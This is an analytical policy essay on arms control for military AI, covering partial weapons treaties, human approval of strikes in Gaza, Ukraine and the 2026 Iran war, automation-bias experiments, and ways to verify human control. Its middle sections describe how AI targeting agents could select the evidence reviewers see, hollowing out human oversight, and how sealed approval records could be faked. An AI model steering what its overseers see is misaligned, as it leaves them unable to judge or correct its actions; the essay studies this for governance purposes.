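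A strong agreement thus followed the weak 1996 protocol by only nineteen months, probably because the protocol's weakness persuaded other governments that waiting for the main users of mines was pointless. The protocol did not have the effect Fisher's supporters would hope for, which was to build enough trust among those countries to bring them into a ban. The campaign had begun well before the protocol and would probably have sought a complete ban without it, though perhaps not so soon.

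The ban later lost members where it was hardest to keep. At the start of 2025, all 27 members of the European Union belonged to the treaty (Amnesty International, *The ghost of a century past. Anti-personnel mines are back in Europe*). Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. In its official notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), Poland cited the danger that an enemy might exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". The Polish government plans to make anti-personnel mines for the first time since the Cold War, according to *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (Erling, Florkiewicz and Charlish, 2026).

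The Mine Ban Treaty does not allow a country at war to complete its withdrawal. Ukraine therefore could not leave, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other parties replied that the treaty does not permit suspension (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Landmine Monitor has since found that Ukraine has used mines. The treaty still binds 162 countries, including new members Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga (ABC News, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026).

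The five countries that left are still parties to the 1996 protocol, so they must still make their mines detectable and either fence and mark the minefields or use mines that stop working by themselves. The narrow agreement has become a useful fallback now that the broad one no longer binds them. This is an argument for keeping a stage-specific commitment in force even if states later adopt a general rule on human control.

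### Comparing the four cases

| First agreement | Line of division | Substitute left open | Duty to continue | Years to the next agreement | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Where the bomb explodes | Underground tests | An aim stated in the preamble | 11 to the 150-kiloton limit, 33 to the full ban | Full ban not in force, but only North Korea has tested this century |
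| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Type of weapon | Chemical weapons | A binding duty to negotiate on chemical weapons | 21 | Both conventions in force, inspections only for chemical weapons |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | The effect the weapon is designed to have | Dazzling lasers and lasers aimed at equipment | None | No further agreement after 31 | In force, never extended |
| Revised mines protocol, 1996 | Technical features and placement | Mines that meet the requirements | No duty to negotiate a ban | 1.6, outside the CCW | Full ban binds 162 states after five withdrawals |

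In these cases, a duty to keep negotiating did not make the next agreement come sooner. The next agreement came fastest after a protocol that contained no such duty, while the binding duty of 1972 to negotiate on chemical weapons was followed by a 21-year wait. Such duties may still be useful, because negotiators are most likely to write one when they already expect the next step to be difficult, as they did with chemical weapons.

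The number of countries whose consent was needed seems to explain more about how quickly fuller agreements came. The Ottawa Treaty came quickly because its supporters stopped seeking the consent of the main military powers, and it has never bound them. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed their consent and took far longer, but the United States, Russia and China all joined. Countries could probably reach a fuller agreement on military AI quickly by leaving out the main military powers, as the Ottawa Treaty did.

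Public pressure also depended on whether people could see the harm that remained after the first agreement. The Partial Test Ban stopped the fallout that people could measure in milk but allowed underground explosions, which the public did not see. The mines protocol did not end the injuries that had started the campaign against mines. A promise that a commander will approve each strike would probably be more like the test ban, because it would remove what people in the survey by Jungherr and colleagues disliked most while software continued to choose targets out of public view.

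Negotiators who want to preserve that pressure could begin with the less popular limits, on sensing or targeting, and leave human approval until last. But governments may agree only to human approval. Supporters would then have to decide whether to accept it and risk losing public interest in the rest, as happened after 1963. They could reduce the risk by making the first agreement expire unless the parties adopt a second by a fixed date. None of these four agreements had such a deadline. A deadline would give governments that value the first agreement a reason to finish the second, but any government that regretted signing could escape by waiting for the first to expire.

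### Why four famous cases are not enough

Historians remember these treaties because something dramatic followed them, whether a fuller treaty, a secret programme or a wave of withdrawals. Few people discuss the partial agreements that led to nothing larger. In 1977, for example, states banned the hostile use of techniques that modify the environment, such as altering the weather, and in 1980 the CCW banned weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. Counting such cases would make partial agreements look less likely to lead to fuller ones, except where nobody wanted a fuller one, as may be true of the X-ray rule.

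It is just as serious to leave out subjects on which governments held out for a full agreement, because they are needed to judge whether partial agreements delay full ones. Countries in Geneva have had a mandate since 1995 to negotiate a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, but they have no treaty, partial or complete. By contrast, willing states banned most cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, in 2008 without an earlier protocol on that weapon. The demining charity MAG says the Ottawa Treaty inspired the ban. In 2011, when the major users offered a weaker CCW protocol, many of the same states rejected it because they feared it would legitimise the weapons they had just banned.

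The chemical convention and the comprehensive test ban also both opened for signature just after the Cold War, in 1993 and 1996. Relations between the great powers probably explain that timing better than the terms of the 1972 and 1963 agreements do. If so, the waits of 21 and 33 years mostly reflect how long the Cold War lasted, and they are a poor guide to how soon a first agreement on military AI would lead to another.

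### What would settle the point

A researcher could list every proposal to limit or ban a type of weapon that has reached formal talks since 1945, including those that failed. The list would show when talks on each proposal began and when states reached any partial or full agreement. For each year after talks began, the researcher should compare the chance of a full agreement for proposals that already had a partial one with the chance for those that did not. Comparing average waits would be unfair, because a proposal that states settle fully in its second year has no time to reach a partial agreement first.

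Subjects that are easy to agree on might attract both partial and fuller agreements, which would make the partial ones look helpful even if they made no difference. The most informative comparison would be between partial agreements that narrowly succeeded and others that narrowly failed for an unrelated reason, such as a change of government or the shooting down of a spy plane at a critical point in the talks. There may be only a few dozen usable subjects, so the comparison would give only a rough answer.

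A more direct test is possible if some states sign a promise on human approval while others do not. Researchers could poll both groups of countries with the same questions about targeting software, before the signing and every year for five years after it. They could also count parliamentary questions, news reports and donations to the campaigns. If interest in limits on targeting software fell among signatories and held steady elsewhere, the first agreement would probably be removing pressure for the next. If interest held steady in both groups, and the signatories began talks on software sooner than the rest, Fisher's supporters would have evidence that last century's treaties cannot provide.

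## Does a human approval step still decide anything when AI does the rest?

Governments would probably accept human approval of each strike more readily than any other commitment, but critics say an army could keep that commitment while software makes all the important decisions beforehand. In June 2026 a coalition of campaign groups warned that a "human in the loop" risked becoming a way of "rubber-stamping" killing at far greater speed and scale, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026).

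An approval step still decides something if reviewers reject some targets, and reject wrong targets more often than correct ones. Armies seldom publish rejection rates, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### Gaza and Ukraine

Most of what is public about Israel's use of AI in Gaza dates from 2023 and 2024, and its systems may work differently now. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli military until January 2023, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that one system had produced 100 new targets a day in Gaza in 2021, compared with about 50 a year in the past. He said the military attacked about half of them. That suggests somebody was still choosing which targets to attack, although an army may also skip a target because it has no aircraft available.

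The best-known claims about human review come from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers quoted in April 2024 by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. They said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, and the officers' main check was that the person was a man. They also said they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The magazine reported that the military accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas member Lavender marked.

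The Israeli military denies these reports, according to Newswav, a news aggregator. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) recounts that the military has described its information systems as "merely tools" for analysts. In 2024 the military said that analysts must independently verify each target. Both accounts could be partly true, because an army could require an independent check and its officers could still spend only 20 seconds on it.

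In Ukraine, both sides use AI to process data and select targets. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI analysed more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month and put the targets it found on a map. But in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Ukrainian drone makers say they leave the final strike to an operator. One developer said automatic targeting would catch less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

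Ukrainian operators therefore have a real decision to make, but mainly because the software is not good enough to replace them. According to American figures published in 2024, Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme, was also less accurate than human analysts. It identified about 60% of objects correctly, and less than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, while the analysts identified 84%. This reason for keeping a person involved will weaken as the software improves.

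### The war with Iran

The United States relied heavily on AI when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day.

They chose and ranked targets with the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir developed from the earlier programme. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the American command for the Middle East was already feeding it 179 sources of data in 2024. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user can select a target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result in the same program. Claude, a language model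 made by Anthropic, lets users ask questions about the data in ordinary language and helps them find patterns in it.

American officials have mostly spoken about speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance. None of these statements gives the time a reviewer spent on one target. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, calls the windows for review "exceedingly small" but gives no figure.

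Staff numbers give a rough idea of how little time reviewers might have. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If 20 people split 1,000 targets over an eight-hour day, each target would get less than ten minutes of staff time, compared with 16 hours for a staff of 2,000. These are not estimates for Iran, where the number of reviewers is not public and staff had prepared many of the targets years earlier.

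Software that speeds up targeting can leave analysts as much time for judgment as they had before, or more. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. Suppose a target once took ten hours, including 18 minutes of analysis. If software now does all the collecting, an analyst can spend ten hours judging that target, or can judge 33 targets in the same time with 18 minutes for each. The analyst has less than 18 minutes per target only if the army wants more than 33 judged in those ten hours.

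### Two strikes that people approved

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that the staff had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that the US military rejected his claim. A human commander ordered the attack, but he would not have considered the vehicle if the software had not flagged it.

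The deadliest mistake of the Iran war came on its first day, when an American missile struck a girls' school in Minab. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while other reports put it above 170. The building had once belonged to a military base, and American records still listed it as a military site.

Early accounts blamed people rather than AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published in March, relied largely on unnamed sources and former officers who thought the base had probably been on a list that analysts had built up over decades. Human reviewers would normally have checked the base again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. But without comparing old and new satellite pictures, they had little reason to suspect that part of it was now a school. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times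 report, investigators later found that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in a 2019 note that nobody else saw. By November, media reports citing American officials also mentioned ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had still not published its own inquiry.

Minab is therefore good evidence that approval can fail when the reviewer never receives the necessary information, though it is weak evidence that AI made the mistake. The same thing could happen without AI, as in 1988, when the overwhelmed crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

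Better software might have prevented the strike on the school, since a computer can compare old and new pictures of every site on a list. But Shabibi analysed American operations in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The military keeps secret which strikes used the software, so the analysis cannot show that Maven increased the harm either.

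### Experiments on trusting machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little deferred to it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

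The participants were members of the public, and the study predates the systems used in Iran. Its most useful suggestion for armies is that officers given a short introduction to AI could defer to it more than officers with no training.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, found stronger deference. Participants saw images flash by, decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to kill it. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. Making people decide before they see the machine's advice is therefore not enough to protect their judgment.

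Professional experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the supposed AI rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% correctly when it was right and about 45% when it was wrong.

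Holbrook's participants could gain nothing by following random advice, but a reviewer of targets can gain from following software that is usually right. If it is right nine times out of ten, it makes sense to trust it most of the time, and a reviewer who overrules it carelessly will add mistakes. The three studies also did not compare short reviews with long ones. Researchers could do this by giving serving officers old nominations, some known to be wrong, and randomly allowing 40 seconds, five minutes or 20 minutes for each. They would need to count the correct nominations that officers rejected as well as the wrong ones they caught, because an officer could catch every wrong one by rejecting them all.

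### What happens when the list grows

Until someone runs that experiment, only assumed numbers can illustrate the effect of volume. Suppose four reviewers work eight-hour shifts, one person reviews each nomination, and 10% of nominations are wrong, which is the error rate +972's sources gave for Lavender. A similar rate could also arise from small errors in several programs, because military systems often feed one algorithm's output into the next, as Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute describes in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. If three programs in a row were each right 97% of the time and erred independently, about 9% of the results would contain a mistake.

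| | 100 nominations a day | 3,000 nominations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each review | 19 minutes | 38 seconds |
| Wrong nominations | 10 | 300 |
| Share of wrong nominations that reviewers catch (assumed) | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong targets approved | 2 | 240 |

A person approves every strike in both columns, so the army keeps its promise on authorization. Nominations rise thirtyfold, but the number of wrong targets approved rises 120-fold. If reviewers could still catch 80% of the mistakes on the longer list, they would approve 60 wrong targets. The other 180 wrong approvals result from the shorter reviews.

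The hurried review also does much less to improve the list. If reviewers approve every correct nomination, wrong targets make up about 2% of what they approve in the first case and 8% in the second, compared with 10% if there were no review. Even with the hurried review, the figure might still be 10%, because reviewers who rejected 20% of all nominations at random would also catch 20% of the wrong ones. An army's high rejection rate therefore does not show that its reviewers are exercising judgment.

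### Agents that choose the evidence

The calculation assumes that reviewers could catch most mistakes with enough time, but they may not be able to if software also chooses the evidence they see. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) makes this argument about agents built on large language models. Such an agent receives a goal in ordinary language, breaks it into smaller tasks, uses databases and sensors to carry them out, and repeats this until it meets the goal.

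In the search for rocket launchers, a commander might type "find the trucks that fired on us this morning". Davidovic identifies four features of agents that would affect what happens next:

- **Initiative.** The agent can send a drone for a second look without asking anyone.
- **Interpretation.** It can read a patrol's written report and settle how it fits with a conflicting radar track.
- **Pursuit of goals.** It can set its own smaller goals and reorder them when the situation changes.
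- **Memory.** It can accept a less certain match because shade from trees altered a truck's colour in an earlier search.

Conventional software can refer a case to a person whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level. An AI agent can determine when to refer a case, and even if engineers write a rule for this, a language model may have to interpret it. Davidovic concludes that the agent processes both the commander's intention and the evidence, which largely determine what the army strikes, before a person approves anything.

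Davidovic's test of human judgment is whether it helps explain why the army struck one target and not another. She compares the approving officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left his alibi out of the file. The omission explains the charge, even though the prosecutor signed it. Davidovic answers the objection that people could supervise the AI agent by arguing that it makes too many choices too quickly, so they would need another AI system to do the supervising.

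The comparison also shows a weakness in the argument. The police officer is human, and human staffs have always decided what commanders see. If approving a decision involved no judgment whenever someone else had selected the evidence, most commanders before AI would not have exercised any. But it may be much harder to find out afterwards why an AI agent left something out. An analyst can be questioned and may remember the reason, while a language model's explanation may not describe what produced its choice.

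Davidovic says it is unclear how far armies have adopted such agents. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 plans for them "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and Maven already offers its users interactive assistants. For now, the argument is stronger as a forecast than as a description of how the Iran targets were chosen.

If the forecast is right, it is also a problem for a single rule on human control, because an army could claim to meet it with the same empty signature. Davidovic advises governments to rely less on human judgment where it cannot be effective. Her proposals include better testing and some instructions that no language model is allowed to interpret. A fixed rule that sends every uncertain match to a person would be one such instruction, and a fairly good commitment for the targeting stage.

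### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier has already tried to limit one part of the decision to use force. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its terms restricted using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, but did not stop the military from using it to help find and rank targets for people to approve. The weapons restriction therefore resembled an authorization commitment made by a company instead of a state.

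In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that a renegotiated contract allow "any lawful use" of Claude and drop the two restrictions. Anthropic refused. According to CSIS, the Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which requires military contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court and had mixed results by spring. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX agreed to supply their models for classified networks.

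Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed about who should set such limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was being punished for insisting on guardrails. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said no contractor would dictate how the military used its weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. A government could hold Hegseth's view and still promise other governments that people will approve each strike.

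Even so, the dispute counts against the charge that an army loses nothing by accepting a limit on autonomous weapons, since the Pentagon was willing to give up a model it was using in a war rather than accept such a limit in a contract. The dispute also supports the loophole charge, because Claude helped to produce targets in Iran while Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons was still in dispute, and the restriction did not prohibit that use. One company also cannot maintain such a limit for long if its competitors will supply the same service without it. A commitment by the state would apply whichever company's model the army used.

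### Limits on time, information and volume

Supporters of stage-specific commitments can reply that a promise of human approval could also set a minimum time for each review, list what the reviewer must see and cap the number of nominations per person. The table shows the effect of a ten-minute minimum on the army with 3,000 nominations a day if reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes they can see.

| Arrangement | Reviewers | Nominations reviewed | Wrong targets approved |
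|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only, 38 seconds each | 4 | 3,000 | 240 |
| Ten minutes each, same staff | 4 | 192 | About 4 |
| Ten minutes each, more staff | 63 | 3,000 | 60 |
| Ten minutes each, more staff, half of the mistakes invisible on the screen | 63 | 3,000 | 180 |

A minimum review time helps a lot if reviewers can see what is wrong. It also limits volume without a separate cap, because one person can finish only 48 ten-minute reviews in an eight-hour shift. But the last row resembles what seems to have happened at Minab, where more time with the same outdated file would probably have changed nothing.

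Better information may be the easiest of the three improvements to make. The commitment could require the screen to show the date of the latest image, an older image for comparison and any recorded doubts about the target's status. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so do not get them. The experiments also suggest requiring a second person to decide when a reviewer's first judgment differs from the software's recommendation, because the reviewer is likely to defer to the software.

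These additions make the promise more useful but harder to negotiate. Most of them regulate how people check a target, which belongs to the targeting stage, so an authorization commitment that gives human approval a real effect also requires a commitment on targeting. To keep the fuller promise, the army in the table would have to hire 59 more reviewers or strike far fewer targets, so it might refuse to sign.

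A mobile rocket launcher may also leave before a ten-minute review ends. Negotiators could allow a shorter review for targets that are about to move or fire, but commanders would then have a reason to call more targets urgent. The exception would be safer if it covered only objects that are military by nature and that someone has just seen in use, such as a launcher that has fired a salvo. Buildings from old target lists don't move, so reviewers would still have to spend the full ten minutes on them.

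## Can a promise about one stage be checked?

An army that promised a ten-minute review of every target could skip the reviews, and other governments might never find out. Governments have accepted that kind of risk before by making several promises about single stages of nuclear launch, none of which came with inspections.

### Missiles aimed at the ocean

On 14 January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that the United States and Russia would stop aiming their long-range nuclear missiles at each other. The *Moscow Declaration* (1994), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, has one paragraph on the pledge, which says both presidents would order the "detargeting" of the missiles under their command by 30 May. The paragraph does not define detargeting, provide for inspections or limit how quickly either side could undo it. The promise covered only the targeting stage,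 and each side kept its missiles, crews and launch procedures.

Britain and Russia made the same promise that February, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge*. The United States and China followed in June 1998. Ten days after that announcement, a Pentagon briefer said nobody had yet worked out the details, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting News*.

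The Pentagon reported on 31 May 1994 that it had carried out the agreement with Russia. Its newer missiles now held no targets. The Air Force aimed its 500 older Minuteman III missiles at the ocean because their computers needed a constant reference for alignment. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that either country could restore the old targets within seconds or minutes.

Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional subcommittee that the Russian military had put its missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left their wartime targets in memory (Blair 1997, *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*). He said a single order over a computer network could re-aim all the missiles in silos within ten seconds. A Russian missile launched by accident would automatically switch back to its wartime target, while an American one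 would land in the ocean.

If Blair was right, the promise made accidents less dangerous on one side but had no effect on the other, and neither government could see the difference from outside. To check a missile's target, an inspector would have to read its memory, which also held the war plan. Even then, the inspector would not know where the missile was aimed ten seconds later. Inspecting software that controls whether a weapon waits for human approval could also expose military secrets, and the software could be changed soon afterward.

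### Promises of human control over nuclear weapons

In July 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a broader promise. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, they undertook to keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the sensors and analysts that warn a leader of an attack, and "executing" covers the launch. But the paragraph containing this promise doesn't list the critical actions or mention AI. If software combined satellite and radar data into a warning and an officer read it out to the president, each government could decide for itself whether that officer was in control.

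The American and Chinese statement of November 2024 is much narrower. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) gives it one sentence, which affirms the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two governments had never said this before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The sentence covers authorization but leaves out warning, planning and launch. This omission matters because leaders may have very little time. Blair described Russian procedures that allowed three or four minutes to detect an attack and another three or four for the top leadership to decide. A president in that position would still make the decision, but would base it mostly on the warning system's output.

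Nuclear powers want AI in the stages that the 2024 sentence omits. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, found that all five valued AI for early warning and decision support. They also all endorsed keeping humans in the loop, though it was unclear how far they meant the same thing by it. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) also found broad agreement on human control but no clear definition of the actions it covers.

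The wording has continued to vary since then. The table compares the main versions, most of them taken from the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| Statement | What people must do | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|
| France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | Control "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Potentially all four |
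| United States and China, November 2024 | Control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Authorization |
| US Congress, defence act for 2025 | Take "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions | Execution |
| United States, May 2026 | Be "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions | Potentially all four, but without the words "all actions critical" |
| Russia, 2026 | Play "a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons | None named |

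The 2026 American wording may just be a shorter version of the 2022 promise. It could also allow software to perform some critical actions alone, as long as a person takes part at some point in informing the president and at some point in carrying out the order.

### What followed in 2025 and 2026

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a non-binding resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. The resolution also urges nuclear powers to publish policies ensuring that such systems will not start a decision on nuclear use on their own. It asks them to voluntarily tell other states how they carry out those policies, and puts the subject back on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

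The 2026 NPT review conference gave the nuclear powers an opportunity to agree on common wording. Russia and the United States described their policies in national reports, but the conference was the third in a row to end without a consensus document. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, gives this account in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) and adds that the nuclear powers have held no sustained talks on putting the principle into practice.

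Kimball proposes more exact promises. Warning software would have no physical connection to the systems that authorize a launch, and no AI would select nuclear targets. These would be stage-specific commitments, though Kimball does not call them that. The first might be easier to inspect because it concerns wiring as well as code, but few governments would let a rival examine the wiring of their nuclear command system.

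The American and Chinese presidents met three times in 2026. Their May summit in Beijing produced no joint statement or signed agreement, according to Salát's *Much Ado About Nothing*. The AI "protocol" that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced there concerned keeping AI models away from non-state groups (CFR's *Trump Wraps China Visit*). In September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times' *'Under human control'*, 2026). The two governments did agree to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

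On 20 November, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, Bessent described an understanding that went beyond nuclear weapons. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two versions he gave in the same interview. One was that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

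Read literally, "any military decisions" would cover every stage of every strike. The other version would require one human decision at the start of a campaign. The United States met that standard in Iran when its president ordered the attack, and would have met it even if software had then chosen all 13,000 targets. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

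### Why nuclear launch was easier

Governments could easily promise human control of nuclear launch because the decision almost never arises. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the promise does not slow down day-to-day military operations. In the Iran war, by contrast, American forces struck about 340 targets a day, and a rule requiring human approval would have applied to each one.

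The promise also needed few participants. Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, three wrote the 2022 paper and two made the 2024 statement. But most armies and some armed groups can obtain conventional weapons that use AI, so an army deciding whether to limit itself has many possible enemies to consider.

Leaders also have little wish to let a machine decide on nuclear war, because they want to keep control of their own arsenals whatever their rivals do. Each therefore has a reason to keep the promise even if nobody checks. The 2022 paper presents human control as "long-standing policy", which makes the commitment shallow in the sense used by Downs and colleagues. One partial exception is Perimeter, a Russian system known informally as the "dead hand". Blair described it as a way to ensure almost automatic retaliation if an attack killed the leadership, though the General Staff had to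 activate it first.

Conventional forces lack this motive for keeping the promise, because jamming or a faster enemy may tempt them to let weapons choose targets. Before giving up that option, an army would therefore want to know whether its enemy was keeping the same promise.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, offers a general explanation of why such assurance is hard to get. A government will limit its weapons only if it can see enough of a rival's forces to detect cheating in time. But the access that reveals cheating can also reveal where the rival's weapons are and how to defeat them. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, they cannot agree, even though the limit would benefit both. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms competition between the world wars,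 in the Cold War and in the inspections of Iraq after 1991.

The problem could arise with AI in the search for rocket launchers. To confirm that analysts examined the evidence on each truck, a foreign inspector would want to see the images they used. Those images would show how sharp the army's cameras are and which features its software looks for. The enemy could use that knowledge to disguise its launchers.

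Vaynman and Tristan Volpe developed the argument for technologies with both civilian and military uses in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They ask how easily an outsider can distinguish the two uses, and how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is deeply built in. The prospects for agreement are worst when both are true, as they seem to be for AI, where the same language model can summarise invoices or rank targets.

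Full access to a model might not be enough to check a promise either. Fujimoto and Benz note that researchers are trying to translate the inner workings of neural networks into terms people can understand, but that these methods do not yet produce evidence all experts would accept as conclusive. This is less of an obstacle for a promise about human approval, because inspectors could learn whether a person approved a strike without understanding why the software recommended it.

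### What an outsider could observe

How much an outsider could learn differs from stage to stage. The table applies this to the four sample commitments.

| Stage and commitment | Visible without the army's help | Visible with inspections or records | Likely to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing: nominate only vehicles, in a fixed area and period | Where drones fly; strikes outside the area | The area and time limits loaded before a mission | People whom the software flagged on another system |
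| Targeting: a person confirms each target | What the strike hit; older satellite pictures of the site | Which images the analyst opened and for how long | Evidence the software left out; whether the analyst thought about it |
| Authorization: a commander approves each strike | Almost nothing | Who approved, when, and what was on the screen | Whether the approval involved any judgment |
| Execution: a person can watch and abort | Radio signals or a control cable; parts of recovered weapons | A demonstration of the abort command; logs of the data link | Whether anyone was watching during a particular strike |

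The execution stage gives outsiders the most to examine, because enemies recover weapons and their engineers can take them apart. A munition with no receiver cannot receive an order to abort. Finding a receiver proves less, since the army might launch the weapon and then not monitor it.

The damage from a strike doesn't show whether a commander authorized it. But authorization is a single act at a definite time, so it is the easiest of the four stages to record. Outsiders can therefore check a promise about authorization only if they can trust the army's own records.

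### Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records

Two physicists, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, designed such records for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who campaign for limits on military robots. As Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, explain, nobody can realistically prove that a weapon's software contains no autonomous mode. They therefore proposed checking afterwards whether a person had ordered a particular attack. The system would work as follows:

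1. The commander and the operator each carry a physical key that contains an identifying code. The weapon does not work without the keys.
2. The control console saves what the operator saw, the commands it received and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
3. The army keeps the part of this record that runs up to and includes the orders to select and attack the target.
4. A device called a "glass box", whose design is open to everyone, stores the time of the order and a hash of the record. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. If anyone later changes even one bit of the file, the code no longer matches.
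5. A similar box on the weapon detects the shot and notes the time. The console's box sends it the hash and time stamp, which shows that the weapon was in contact with that console.
6. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, test the boxes and copy the codes. They do not see the records themselves.
7. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks the army for that one record and recalculates the hash. A match shows that nobody has altered the record since the attack, and the order must carry an earlier time than the shot.

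This design eases the difficulty Coe and Vaynman describe, because the army discloses almost nothing unless someone questions a strike. The seal also does not expire, so a treaty could let an army wait to open its records until the war was over or its sensors were obsolete.

Gubrud and Altmann would open a record only when there was evidence of a breach. Random checks could also find breaches that leave no visible sign. If 1% of an army's strikes had no human approval, inspectors who opened 100 records at random would have a 63% chance of finding at least one such strike. Opening 300 records, about 2% of the total in a campaign of 13,000 strikes, would raise the chance to 95%.

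### What the seals cannot prove

Gubrud and Altmann called their design a conceptual sketch and admitted that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. A seal shows that a file has not changed since someone sealed it, but an army could seal a false file. It might feed the console a staged video or have a clerk press the button for every target the software proposes. The time stamps would make staging harder, because the army would have to produce the false record before the shot.

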